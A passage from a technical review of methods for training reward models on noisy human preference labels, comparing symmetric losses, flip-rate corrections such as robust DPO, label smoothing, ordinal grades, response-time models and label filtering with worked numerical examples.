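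The preference for model A is wrong if raters are evenly split for a reason other than the answers being close in quality. Suppose the 10% of pairs with a flip rate of 0.45 are long calculations in which one answer contains an error that few raters can find. The true gap might be 3, with rating errors 15 times their usual size, which gives the same flip rate, σ(−3/15) = 45%. Model A then loses 0.30 points per pair, and model B is much better. Model B is also better if every wrong sign is equally serious, as when each wrongly approved output breaks a rule. The recorded labels are identical in all these cases, so a developer can distinguish them only by having experts check some of the evenly split pairs.

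### Symmetric losses for preferences

Two recent papers apply symmetric losses to preference data. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) treats reward modelling as binary classification and proves that noise that depends on the label is equivalent to symmetric noise. This might be because the order of the answers in a comparison can be randomized. For example, if raters flip 30% of labels when the first answer is better and 10% when the second is, randomizing the order gives every pair an average flip rate of 20%. The paper also proves that a broad family of losses, including suitable symmetric ones, improves the trained language model, and it proposes a training method, SymPO, based on this result.

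In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) directly target noise near the boundary with a loss called Soft-TAC. The loss is 1 − tanh(αs) when the label agrees with a positive predicted gap s and 1 + tanh(αs) when it doesn't, so the two values always add up to 2. Since tanh is a rescaled logistic function, Soft-TAC is a rescaled sigmoid loss, and the constant α sets its steepness.

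The paper's noise-tolerance theorem allows the flip rate to vary between pairs, as when a rater struggles with very similar clips of behaviour. For comparisons, it requires only flip rates below one half and a very large α. But models A and B are a counterexample unless some available reward function agrees with every clean preference. The paper makes that assumption for an earlier theorem, and it is necessary here too. A very large α is also impractical because the loss becomes almost flat except at the boundary, which leaves too little gradient for training.

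In three simulated control tasks, reward models trained with Soft-TAC matched or outperformed those trained with log loss. In the driving simulator Gran Turismo 7, the Soft-TAC models captured distinct driving styles better. These results are evidence for Soft-TAC overall, but they don't establish that it tolerates noise near the boundary.

Symmetric losses also discard what that noise reveals about the size of reward gaps. If raters choose output A with probability p, the expected sigmoid loss is

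p − (2p − 1) · σ(s).

When raters prefer one output with probability p above one half, the expected sigmoid loss keeps falling as s, that output's predicted score lead, increases. With p = 0.55, log loss is lowest at a lead of 0.2, but sigmoid loss is lowest when the two scores are infinitely far apart, just as it is with p = 0.95. The model may rank the outputs correctly, but its scores don't measure how strongly raters prefer one of them. The same is true of log loss on error-free comparisons.

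### Correcting for an assumed flip rate

Another approach keeps log loss and corrects it for the expected number of flips. Natarajan and colleagues proposed the method for classifiers in 2013. If ε is the flip rate, the corrected loss for a recorded label y is

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(s, y) − ε · ℓ(s, other label)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see that it works, average over the two labels a rater might record. The clean label appears with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. The terms for the wrong label cancel, and the weight on the clean label is

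[(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) = 1.

The expected corrected loss therefore equals the loss on the clean label. For a symmetric loss, the correction only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so it doesn't change which model has the lowest loss.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies this correction to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores each answer as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. Training minimizes the usual Bradley–Terry log loss on the difference between the two answers' scores. Robust DPO replaces this loss with the formula above, and the same change works for an ordinary reward model.

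Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified language model with d adjustable weights and n labels, the error of robust DPO is at most of order

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε).

Keeping this bound constant takes 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20% as with no flips, and 25 times as many at 40%. In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, robust DPO withstood random label flips better than ordinary DPO or label smoothing. The theory assumes the flip rate ε is known, but in practice it is tuned by cross-validation.

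When the true flip rate is ρ but the developer assumes ε, the terms no longer cancel. The expected loss gives the correct label a weight of (1 − ε − ρ)/(1 − 2ε) and the wrong label a weight of (ρ − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With an assumed rate of 0.2, the weights are:

| True flip rate | Weight on correct label | Weight on wrong label | Predicted gap with the lowest log loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 1.30 | −0.30 | no limit, loss falls below zero |
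| 10% | 1.17 | −0.17 | no limit, loss falls below zero |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.00 | no limit, loss approaches zero |
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.61 |
| 45% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

The first row shows a clear pair. As its predicted gap grows in the right direction, the loss for the correct label approaches zero and the loss for the wrong label grows roughly as fast as the gap. Because the wrong label's weight is −0.30, each extra point of predicted gap lowers the total by about 0.3, and the total has no lower bound. At a gap of 10, the expected loss is −3. In DPO, the gap can grow without limit only if the probability of the rejected answer falls towards zero.

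In the last row, the two outputs are close in quality, and the method under-corrects. Raters choose the better output 55% of the time, so the correct label starts with 55% of the weight. The correction raises that weight only to 58%, while a full correction would raise it to 100%.

These mistakes don't cancel out if ε equals the average flip rate. With log loss, the expected corrected loss on a pair is

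clean loss + (ρ − ε) · m / (1 − 2ε),

where m is the predicted gap, counted as positive when its sign is right. When noise lies near the boundary, ρ is low on the pairs where m tends to be large, so the extra term is usually negative on average. Suppose half the pairs have a flip rate of 2% and a predicted gap of 4, and the rest have a flip rate of 38% and a predicted gap of 0.5. The average flip rate is exactly 20%. The clean loss averages 0.25, but the corrected loss averages −0.28, and training can lower it further by widening the gaps on the clear pairs.

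A negative average training loss is therefore a reason to suspect that the assumed noise rate ε is too high for many pairs. It can also occur when the network has memorized its labels. If each pair has one label, the corrected loss on that label has no lower limit, whether the label is right or wrong, even when ε is correct.

### Counting the same noise twice

Chowdhury and colleagues apply the flips on top of the Bradley–Terry model, so their ε is the rate of careless errors only. The overall rate of wrong labels, which is easy to confuse with ε, also includes the errors on close comparisons that log loss already allows for.

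The next table shows what happens when Bradley–Terry raters make no careless slips and a developer corrects for some anyway:

| True gap | Learned gap, 10% assumed | Learned gap, 20% assumed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 3.71 | no limit |
| 4 | no limit | no limit |

If the gaps are standard normal, these raters flip 32.5% of labels overall. Using that figure in the formula would remove the upper limit from every gap above 0.73. The flip rate on the clearest pairs is a better source for ε, and in the *Llama 2* safety data that rate is at most about 6%.

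### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the loss in the opposite direction. Instead of treating a recorded label as certain, the developer gives it a weight of 1 − ε and gives the other label a weight of ε:

(1 − ε) · ℓ(s, y) + ε · ℓ(s, other label).

This loss is called conservative DPO when it is applied to DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues trained reward models with the same loss and got better results than ordinary training on noisy data.

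If raters choose an output with probability p, smoothing makes ε + (1 − 2ε)p the best prediction, which compresses large gaps just as careless slips do. With ε = 0.1 and raters who slip 10% of the time, the slips shrink a true gap of 1 to 0.78, and smoothing shrinks it further to 0.61. Smoothing moves every probability towards one half without crossing it, so a flexible model keeps the same boundary. Its main benefit is to keep scores finite. A network that memorizes a single label for a pair would otherwise push the two scores further and further apart, but with ε = 0.1 the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2.

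A developer can also include the slips in the predicted probability and use

−log[ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(s)],

where s is positive when the model agrees with the label. Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss as biased, because its expected value on recorded labels differs from the log loss on clean ones. But what matters for the scores is where the loss is lowest. For Bradley–Terry raters who slip at rate ε, that is at the true gap. If ε is too high, this loss overstates gaps in the same way as the flip-rate correction, but it never falls below zero. A single label can't cost more than −log ε, or 2.3 when ε is 0.1. The price is that the loss isn't convex, so training may settle on a poor solution.

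The losses differ most in how strongly a contradictory label pulls on the predicted gap. This table gives the slope of each loss when ε = 0.1:

| Predicted gap that the label contradicts | Log loss | Sigmoid loss | Loss with slips included | Label smoothing | Flip-rate correction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
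| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.11 |

Sigmoid loss gives almost no weight to a label that contradicts a reward gap of 4. This is sensible if the label is a careless mistake, but it also makes it hard to correct a reward model that is confidently wrong. The loss pulls hardest at a gap of zero, where labels are noisiest. It therefore offers little protection from individual wrong labels near the boundary, though these already do less harm under log loss than wrong labels at large gaps.

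At ε = 0.1, smoothing subtracts 0.1 from the gradient weight of every label, and the flip-rate correction adds 0.125. A wrong label on a clear pair therefore has more weight under robust DPO than under ordinary DPO. Robust DPO relies on the correct labels for similar pairs, which also gain weight, to outweigh the wrong one. All three losses that use ε apply one value to every pair, while losses with a separate flip rate for each pair require a way to estimate those rates.

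### The case for leaving the labels alone

*Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest method, which ignores the noise and picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels.

Their analysis uses the relative signal strength of a case, which for two classes is

(p(x) − 1/2) / (η(x) − 1/2),

or zero if this is negative. Here η is the label probability without noise. When the clean ordering is strict, η is 0 or 1 and the signal strength is 1 − 2ρ(x), the same weight that appeared in the symmetric losses. For any cut-off κ, they prove that

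excess error on clean labels ≤ share of cases with signal of κ or less + (excess error on recorded labels) / κ.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, had proved a similar bound for noise that doesn't move the decision boundary. Their bound generalizes the earlier argument, which set aside the noisiest pairs and limited the mistakes on the rest.

Zhu and colleagues then prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better than ignoring the noise. Suppose up to 4% of cases have too weak a signal. With two classes, any method that uses only recorded labels can have an excess error of at least 2%, plus a term that shrinks as the number of labels grows. Ignoring the noise guarantees an excess error of at most 4%, plus a similar term.

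This guarantee requires the best classifier for the recorded labels to be among those the learner can choose. If it is, the problem with models A and B can't arise in the long run, because a model with no excess error is available and beats both. The result also compares methods by their worst case over many kinds of noise, so it doesn't rule out gains from knowing more about the raters. The correctly specified Bradley–Terry fit needed a hundredth as many labels as the worst case with the same noise exponent.

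Ignoring noise is riskier when flips depend on the label, especially on close calls. Cannings and colleagues give a condition for the boundary to stay in place, which becomes stricter as η approaches one half. Suppose raters flip 10% of negative labels. On a case with η = 0.95, they can flip up to 48% of positive labels before the majority label changes. With η = 0.55, the limit is 17%. The methods above don't correct the resulting shift in the boundary if they assume symmetric flips.

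The choice of model also affects noise tolerance. Cannings and colleagues simulated data with 90% of cases in one class and flipped 30% of labels at random. As the number of labels grew, two flexible methods approached the lowest possible error of 7%. Linear discriminant analysis, which estimates a normal distribution for each class, stayed well above 7% because the flips distort the estimated class shares and averages. Cannings and colleagues prove that under uniform noise, this method usually fails to reach the lowest possible error unless both classes are equally common. The classes are equally common in comparisons presented in random order, but rarely in category labels.

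Large neural networks can memorize wrong labels, and Zhu and colleagues found that ignoring noise worked badly when they trained a whole network. They instead took a network that had learned its features without the noisy labels and trained only a linear classifier on top. They tested this method on six sets of human labels for small images. It beat the best published method on five, with 98.7% accuracy against 97.7% on one ten-class set and 83.2% against 73.8% on the hundred-class set. On the noisiest ten-class set, where 40% of the labels were wrong, it came second with 95.7%. Some of the gain must come from better features, since the competing methods didn't use the same pretrained network.

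On that last set, Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most common label was wrong for at most about 4% of images, so even a 40% error rate left most of the boundaries in place. The closest equivalent for reward models is to freeze the language model and train only the small layer that produces the score, but then the model can't learn features from the preferences.

### Denoising against plain training in simulation

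Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether RIME, a method built for uniform noise, still helps with other kinds. RIME compares each label with the reward model's current prediction. It keeps labels that roughly agree, filters out the rest and reverses some of those. They compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which use labels as they are. Simulated raters judged clips of simulated robots, and the noise affected 10% to 40% of labels.

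Across eight kinds of noise, RIME was not the best of the four methods in 94% of settings on the running task HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that denoising may not generalize. But if all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so RIME did worse than average only on HalfCheetah and better than average on the other two tasks.

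Margin-dependent noise, one of the eight kinds, reverses every label on the pairs to which the reward model currently gives the most similar scores. This is much harsher than human error near the boundary, because a person who guessed on the closest 40% of pairs would flip only half of those labels, or 20% of the total. The partly trained model also determines which pairs count as close, so some of them may have large true gaps.

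The published average returns allow a direct comparison between RIME and PEBBLE on six tasks, each with four noise levels. The table counts the levels, out of four, at which each statement holds:

| Task | RIME beats PEBBLE, uniform noise | RIME beats PEBBLE, margin noise | Margin noise worse than uniform for RIME | Margin noise worse than uniform for PEBBLE |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
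| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Quadruped | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Sweep Into | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Hammer | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Button Press | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| All, out of 24 | 20 | 16 | 19 | 11 |

Moving the noise to close comparisons worsened RIME's performance in 19 of 24 settings, but PEBBLE's in only 11, about the number expected by chance. RIME's advantage shrank, but it still led in 16 of 24 settings. This is weak evidence that RIME is better under margin noise, because each average comes from five runs that often differed widely.

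The log loss helps explain RIME's difficulty with noise near the boundary. If the reward model predicts a gap of 4, the loss is 0.02 for one label and 4.02 for the other, so a wrong label stands out. At a predicted gap of 0.1, the losses are 0.64 and 0.74, so a filter that uses high loss to flag wrong labels can barely distinguish them from correct ones.

When Li and colleagues made errors more likely on clips with similar movements, RIME still learned fairly well on Walker and HalfCheetah, even with 40% noise. They suggest that similar clips have similar rewards, so mislabeling them does little harm. On Walker, they also tried training only on the pairs least likely to be affected by this noise. This consistently beat ordinary RIME when the true percentage of noisy labels was given, but developers seldom know that percentage or which pairs are at risk.

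Li and colleagues also used language models that can read images as raters, so the researchers did not design the mistakes. In CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole, the smallest rater got 45.8% of labels wrong, mostly on images in which the pole stood at similar angles. The trained system still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random (values closer to zero are better). Two larger raters got 7% and 0.8% of labels wrong, and at those error rates the systems trained with uniform noise did slightly better, though each larger rater had only one run. In a harder football task, all the systems failed with either kind of noise.

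## Telling a close call from a mistaken label

A developer could correct each pair for its own rate of careless mistakes, but can't estimate that rate from the recorded labels alone. Suppose 60% of raters prefer output A to output B. If they judge carefully, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of 0.41, which means the two outputs should score close together. But a much larger gap of 4 would also produce 60% if raters reversed about 40% of their choices by mistake. With one label per pair, the dataset contains only an A or a B, which fits both explanations.

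### Two explanations for the same labels

Let u be the chance that a careful rater picks A, and let f be the slip rate, the chance that a rater records the opposite of what they meant to choose. The earlier formula for fitted curves links both to the label probability p:

f = (p − u) / (1 − 2u).

A developer who knows p exactly still has one equation with two unknowns. To find u, they also need both the reward gap and the link function, the curve that converts a reward gap into a careful rater's label probability.

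Knowing that the link function is logistic isn't enough if the slip rate can vary with the gap. Raters who never slip on a gap of Δ produce exactly the same labels as raters who judge a gap of 2Δ and slip with probability σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)):

| Label probability | Gap if raters never slip | Gap if raters slip | Slip rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 24% |
| 0.73 | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.88 | 2 | 4 | 10.5% |
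| 0.98 | 4 | 8 | 1.8% |

More labels can't show which explanation is right. Chains of comparisons can't either, because the gaps add up correctly in both columns. Both explanations rank the outputs in the same order and differ only in the size of the scores. If mistakes depend on something else, for example if they are more common with long answers, an ordinary fit understates the gaps between long answers relative to those between short ones.

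Even if the developer knows u, the formula fails at u = 1/2, and close to that value, dividing by a small number magnifies sampling error. This table shows how many labels it takes to estimate a slip rate of 10% with a standard error of 5 points, if all the labels come from pairs with the same gap and u is known:

| Reward gap | Labels needed |
|---:|---:|
| 4 | 44 |
| 1 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 40,000 |
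| 0 | no number is enough |

Small errors in u distort the estimated slip rate similarly. If p is 0.52 and u is 0.525, the slip rate is 10%. Overestimating u by one percentage point gives 21%, and underestimating it by one point gives −17%, which is impossible. But slips also have the least effect this close to 0.5, where a 10% slip rate only lowers the label probability from 0.525 to 0.52.

### Repeated labels

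If five raters judge the same pair independently and each has a flip rate of 10%, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. At a flip rate of 45%, the majority is wrong 41% of the time. Majority voting therefore removes most mistakes on clear pairs and few on close ones, but it also stretches the score scale.

The vote count is a clue to the flip rate:

| Vote | Chance at a flip rate of 10% | Chance at a flip rate of 45% |
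|:---|---:|---:|
| 5 to 0 | 59% | 7% |
| 4 to 1 | 33% | 32% |
| 3 to 2 | 8% | 61% |

If the two kinds of pair are equally common, 88% of 3-to-2 votes come from pairs with the higher flip rate. A 4-to-1 vote barely helps tell the two kinds apart, because both produce it about equally often.

Measuring the label probability itself takes many more raters. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that estimating this probability to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 97 labels when the probability is 0.5 and 35 when it is 0.1 or 0.9. They consider this workload unacceptable for a whole dataset, but a developer can collect repeated labels for a small sample.

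Asking better raters can reveal why raters disagree, which even an exact label probability doesn't show. In the opening example, suppose experts never slip and their errors of impression are half as large. They would pick A 69% of the time if the gap is 0.41, and almost always if it is 4.

Raters' other labels also help tell a close call from a mistake. If the people who chose B often contradict near-unanimous majorities on other pairs, they are probably careless. This check assumes that wrong labels come from careless raters, so it fails when nearly everyone misjudges a pair, as can happen when a long calculation contains a well-hidden mistake.

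### Grades and ties

A rater who can answer "about equal" gives more information than one who has to choose. Suppose raters call two outputs equal when the perceived gap is less than 1 in either direction, and a slip swaps A and B but leaves ties alone. The two explanations for a 60% preference then predict different answers:

| | A better | About equal | B better |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gap of 0.41, no slips | 36% | 45% | 20% |
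| Gap of 4, 40% slips | 58% | 4% | 38% |

Many ties suggest a close call, while strong preferences in both directions suggest slips or real disagreement between people.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train reward models on grades with a standard statistical method called ordinal regression. The grades run from −3, where the second output is much better, through 0 for a tie to +3, where the first is much better. Six thresholds divide the range of possible gaps into seven intervals, one for each grade. If s is the predicted gap and ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the thresholds on either side of "slightly better", the probability of that grade is

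σ(ζ₂ − s) − σ(ζ₁ − s).

Training fits the thresholds together with the scores. In earlier methods, developers chose such numbers by hand. *Llama 2*, for example, tested a loss that subtracts 3 from the predicted gap for pairs rated "significantly better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better".

The ordinal model estimates the size of the gap from the grades, but it has no slip rate. All its noise comes from errors of impression, so a reversed label on a clear pair can do more harm than in ordinary training. If the lowest threshold is −3 and the predicted gap is 4, a label of −3, the lowest grade, gives a loss of 7.0, compared with 4.0 under the ordinary log loss. The developer could limit this loss by adding a small probability that the rater picks a grade at random.

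Afsharrad and colleagues tested how the model copes with two kinds of corrupted labels. In one test, they moved grades up or down by one level, with equal probability. In the other, they replaced grades with random ones. They then measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs:

| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
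| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving a grade by one level never reverses a preference. "Slightly better" becomes either "better" or a tie, and a tie becomes a slight preference. The first test therefore shows that the model tolerates imprecise grades, but not that it tolerates reversed preferences. The paper describes this noise as systematic, as if a rater always exaggerated, but the direction of each move is random.

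Randomly replacing 25% of the grades on pairs with a clear preference reverses the preference in only about 11% of those pairs, because three of the seven grades favour the wrong output. The paper says that performance at this level of noise matches the result with clean labels. It does on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, but accuracy on RewardBench fell by about four points. No other method was trained on the corrupted labels, so the tests don't show whether the ordinal model is more robust than an ordinary one.

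Without added noise, the ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench and a Bradley–Terry model made 433. When the ordinal model was wrong, it scored the worse answer higher by 0.5 points on average, compared with 3.8 for the Bradley–Terry model. Afsharrad and colleagues infer that the ordinal model's errors are on ambiguous pairs. But they compare raw score differences, and a penalty on large thresholds holds down the ordinal model's scores. Dividing each model's average score difference by the spread of its scores would make the comparison fairer.

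### Response times

A quick choice and a slow one can produce the same label for different reasons. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) uses response times to separate the size of the reward gap from the person's caution. Its main example is the drift diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers evidence with random error until the total reaches b, and they choose A, or −b, and they choose B. The average rate at which evidence builds up, v, represents the reward gap, and b represents caution.

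Under this model, the chance of choosing A is σ(2bv), so choices alone reveal only the product of b and v. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, then

average choice / average response time = v / b.

Multiplying the product bv by the ratio v/b gives v², and dividing the product by the ratio gives b². Two raters who each pick A 60% of the time can therefore look quite different:

| Rater | Rate of evidence v | Caution b | Average time |
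|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful, small gap | 0.10 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Hasty, large gap | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The units of time are arbitrary, but the careful rater takes 16 times as long. The developer can use response times to tell that the second gap is four times as large.

Echenique and colleagues estimate the ratio by minimizing the average of tg²/2 − zg, where t is the response time, z is the choice and g is the predicted ratio. For a fixed pair, this average is lowest when g equals the average choice divided by the average response time. The method still works if people start with a random leaning towards one option, and such leanings help explain why some mistakes are fast. If v is linear in the features, the bound on the expected squared error in v shrinks like 1/n for n choices.

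Echenique and colleagues applied the method to an existing experiment in which people chose between payments at different times. They fitted a model to 100 choices from each person and predicted 40 others, with an average error rate of 6%. Using response times gave better predictions than using choices alone.

Response times are most useful for measuring large gaps in quality. Once raters nearly always choose the better output, further labels add little information about how much better it is, but decisions keep getting faster as the gap grows. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proves that, for linear reward models, the error of the usual log-loss estimate grows exponentially as the true weights grow, while the variance of an estimate that also uses response times grows only linearly. The paper's loss function also limits the damage from errors in the estimated response times,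 and it outperformed log loss on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

Ratings of AI outputs are harder to time than simple choices, because raters must read the answers first. If reading adds 1 unit to the hasty rater's average time in the table, the estimated gap falls from 0.41 to 0.18, and the rater looks more than twice as cautious as before. A developer would need to subtract the reading time or model it separately.

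The method also assumes that caution is constant, at least for each rater, since it can't estimate a separate value of b for every pair from one choice and one response time. It detects haste but not wrong clicks, because a rater who considers a pair carefully takes the same time whether they then press the right button or the wrong one.

### Estimating a slip rate for each pair

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) try to estimate slip rates without collecting extra labels. Their method, flipping-aware direct preference optimization (FA-DPO), assumes that a rater first forms a preference according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that an outside cause such as distraction then reverses it with probability f. The loss is the earlier log loss that includes slips in the predicted probability, except that f now varies between pairs.

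A small logistic model predicts f from three kinds of features:

- the average length of the two answers and the difference between their lengths
- how probable the language model finds the two answers, on average and relative to each other
- the average of the two scores and the size of the gap between them

Training starts with ordinary DPO so that the language model learns some general patterns before it memorizes wrong labels. Training then alternates between updating the slip-rate model and the language model. With 20% of labels flipped in one dataset, accuracy was 97–99% with the initial DPO stage and 77–85% without it.

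The estimated slip rate, f, changes how strongly a label affects training. When the predicted gap is zero, a label's gradient weight is 0.5 if f is 0, 0.1 if f is 40%, and zero if f is 50%. If f is 80%, the weight is −0.3, so training moves the scores towards the opposite of the labelled preference.

In Xu and colleagues' two-stage model, a small margin is different from a high slip rate, although they describe pairs with a slip rate of f = 50% as low-margin pairs that the loss filters out. Labels also split evenly when two answers are equally good and there are no slips, but those labels keep their full weight.

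FA-DPO separates the two causes by assuming that slips follow a simple function of these features and that a single set of scores explains the preferences. If raters reliably prefer accurate answers except when both answers are long, FA-DPO can learn the value of accuracy from short answers and attribute the exceptions to slips. It can't represent a preference for longer answers as a slip, because the features ignore which answer is longer. Including the score gap as a feature creates another problem because the slip-rate model can then roughly approximate the slip rates in the first table above, and the scores can double without changing the fit.

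The paper's proofs don't resolve close calls either. One shows that the loss has the same minimum as the loss on clean labels if the slip rates are correct and none equals one half. The other shows that training finds the right slip-rate model if the preference model is already correct. It also requires every careful rater's label probability to stay at least a fixed distance from one half, which excludes close calls.

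The experiments used simulated flips at several rates. A randomly initialized model gave each pair a flipping score based on its features, and the researchers flipped every label whose score exceeded a threshold. They then let FA-DPO estimate the slip rate from length alone, so that its model wouldn't match the simulation exactly. The following results are for a small language model, Pythia-1B, on HH_Golden, a dataset in which the preferred answers are easy to recognize:

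| Labels flipped | Accuracy of five other methods | Accuracy of FA-DPO |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 97–99% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 93–97% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 83–88% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 72–74% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 57–62% | 98.8% |

The other methods' accuracy is close to the share of labels left intact, as it would be if they had learned the flipped labels as well as the correct ones. This is plausible because the flips follow a rule, with every label above the threshold wrong. A method that assumes flip rates below one half has no basis for reversing those labels. FA-DPO can estimate a flip rate above one half, as this noise requires. For close calls, by contrast, flip rates approach one half from below.

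On UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, FA-DPO scored 70.8% with 40% of labels flipped, while the next best method scored 54.1%. Its lead was similar with larger language models. But before adding flips, Xu and colleagues removed pairs whose quality ratings differed by 0.5 or less, so these experiments contain few of the pairs on which raters err most. When they trained on the full dataset without added flips, FA-DPO's lead shrank to 2.3 points. That smaller lead is better evidence of how the method handles naturally occurring noise.

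### Dropping labels that contradict similar outputs

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, identify suspicious category labels by comparing similar texts. Optimal transport is a mathematical method for matching two collections of items at the lowest total cost. Here it matches labelled outputs with the reward model's predictions:

1. A fixed language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers.
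2. The cost of matching output i's label with the prediction for output j is the squared distance between their texts plus the loss for that label and prediction.
3. The method finds the cheapest matching that uses only a set share of the labels, and leaves the rest out.
4. The reward model trains on the matched labels, and the process repeats.

If nineteen similar answers are labeled "safe" and a twentieth is labeled "unsafe", the odd label is hard to match and the method will probably drop it. The method assumes that similar texts deserve similar scores. This assumption fails when one detail decides the label, such as a wrong digit in one of two otherwise identical solutions. The correct label for the wrong solution then looks like a mistake.

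Dropping high-loss labels works less well on close calls. Suppose ten similar borderline outputs have six "acceptable" labels and four "unacceptable" ones, and the reward model predicts a 60% chance of "acceptable" for each. The "unacceptable" labels each have a loss of 0.92, and the "acceptable" ones 0.51. The method drops mistakes on clear cases first because their loss is higher (3.9 for a label the model gives a 2% chance). If it still has labels to drop, it starts on the four "unacceptable" ones, and if it drops them all, the approval rate for these outputs rises from 60% to 100%.

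The share of labels to drop therefore matters. Pan and colleagues set it with Cleanlab, software that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions. They report these shares of flagged labels in public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged |
|:---|:---|---:|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
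| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The paper calls these estimated noise ratios, but nobody checked whether the flagged labels were wrong. The figure for HH-RLHF may largely reflect how the researchers arranged the data. They count 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons in the HH-RLHF training set, which suggests that they labelled each answer separately as "chosen" or "rejected". A good answer that lost to a better one then looks mislabelled. If raters always picked the better of two randomly drawn answers, a classifier that judged each answer alone would still disagree with at least 25% of these labels.

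In tests with 20% of labels flipped, the method reduced the mean squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.089 to 0.057, slightly better than the 0.062 of the best alternative. Pan and colleagues report these results by the overall flip rates for positive and negative labels, not by distance from the quality threshold. Their theorem about dropping labels bounds the error only on the outputs the method keeps, so it gives no guarantee for the borderline cases the method drops.

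### Discarding close pairs

A developer can avoid estimating slip rates by training only on pairs that look clear. Lin and colleagues train a reward model on all the data, then sort the pairs by the size of the predicted reward gap, which they call the preference difference. They discard the pairs below a cut-off and train a new reward model on the rest.

The paper justifies this by comparing two losses. The expected loss weights each possible label by its probability, while the usual loss counts only the recorded one. For a pair whose recorded label favours the better output, the losses differ by (1 − p) · Δ. The paper averages the square of this difference and concludes that training works best when label probabilities are high and similar across pairs.

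The formula doesn't support discarding the closest pairs, however. Lin and colleagues average (1 − p)² and Δ² separately and multiply the results, as if the two were unrelated. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 1 − p is the flip rate, which depends on the gap, so the squared difference for each pair is:

| Reward gap | (1 − p)² · Δ² |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.072 |
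| 2 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.005 |

The difference between the usual loss and the expected loss is largest at a gap of about 1.3 and disappears at zero, where both labels have the same loss. The calculation assumes that every recorded label favours the better output, but real labels sometimes favour the worse one. Averaged over both possibilities, the usual loss equals the expected loss.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each. Among the 20% of pairs with the largest predicted gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all twelve times on more than half, and on those its answer matched the human label 83% of the time. Among the 20% with the smallest gaps, it gave the same answer every time on fewer than 40%. Predicted gaps therefore contain some information about which pairs are hard to judge, at least for GPT-4.

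Lin and colleagues also report that language models trained with the filtered reward models performed better, for three different base models. Another of their measures, calibrated accuracy, is less informative because it depends on the scale of the scores. It uses σ(s), where s is the difference between the reward model's two scores. If a model ranks 70% of pairs correctly and its two scores always differ by 1, the average probability it gives the preferred answer is 59%. Multiplying all its scores by 4 raises this to 69% without changing any rankings. Training on clear pairs tends to widen the gaps between scores, so the measure can improve for that reason alone.

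Despite these gains, discarding close pairs can lose information. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and gaps are standard normal, the closest 40% of pairs supply about 47% of the information about the direction of the weights, which determines the ranking. Discarding them is therefore slightly worse than discarding 40% of the dataset at random. It loses nothing if raters guess on those pairs, and it may help if a shared bias decides close calls. The best-of-N experiments by Pukdee and colleagues suggest that wide margins help most when labels are scarce.

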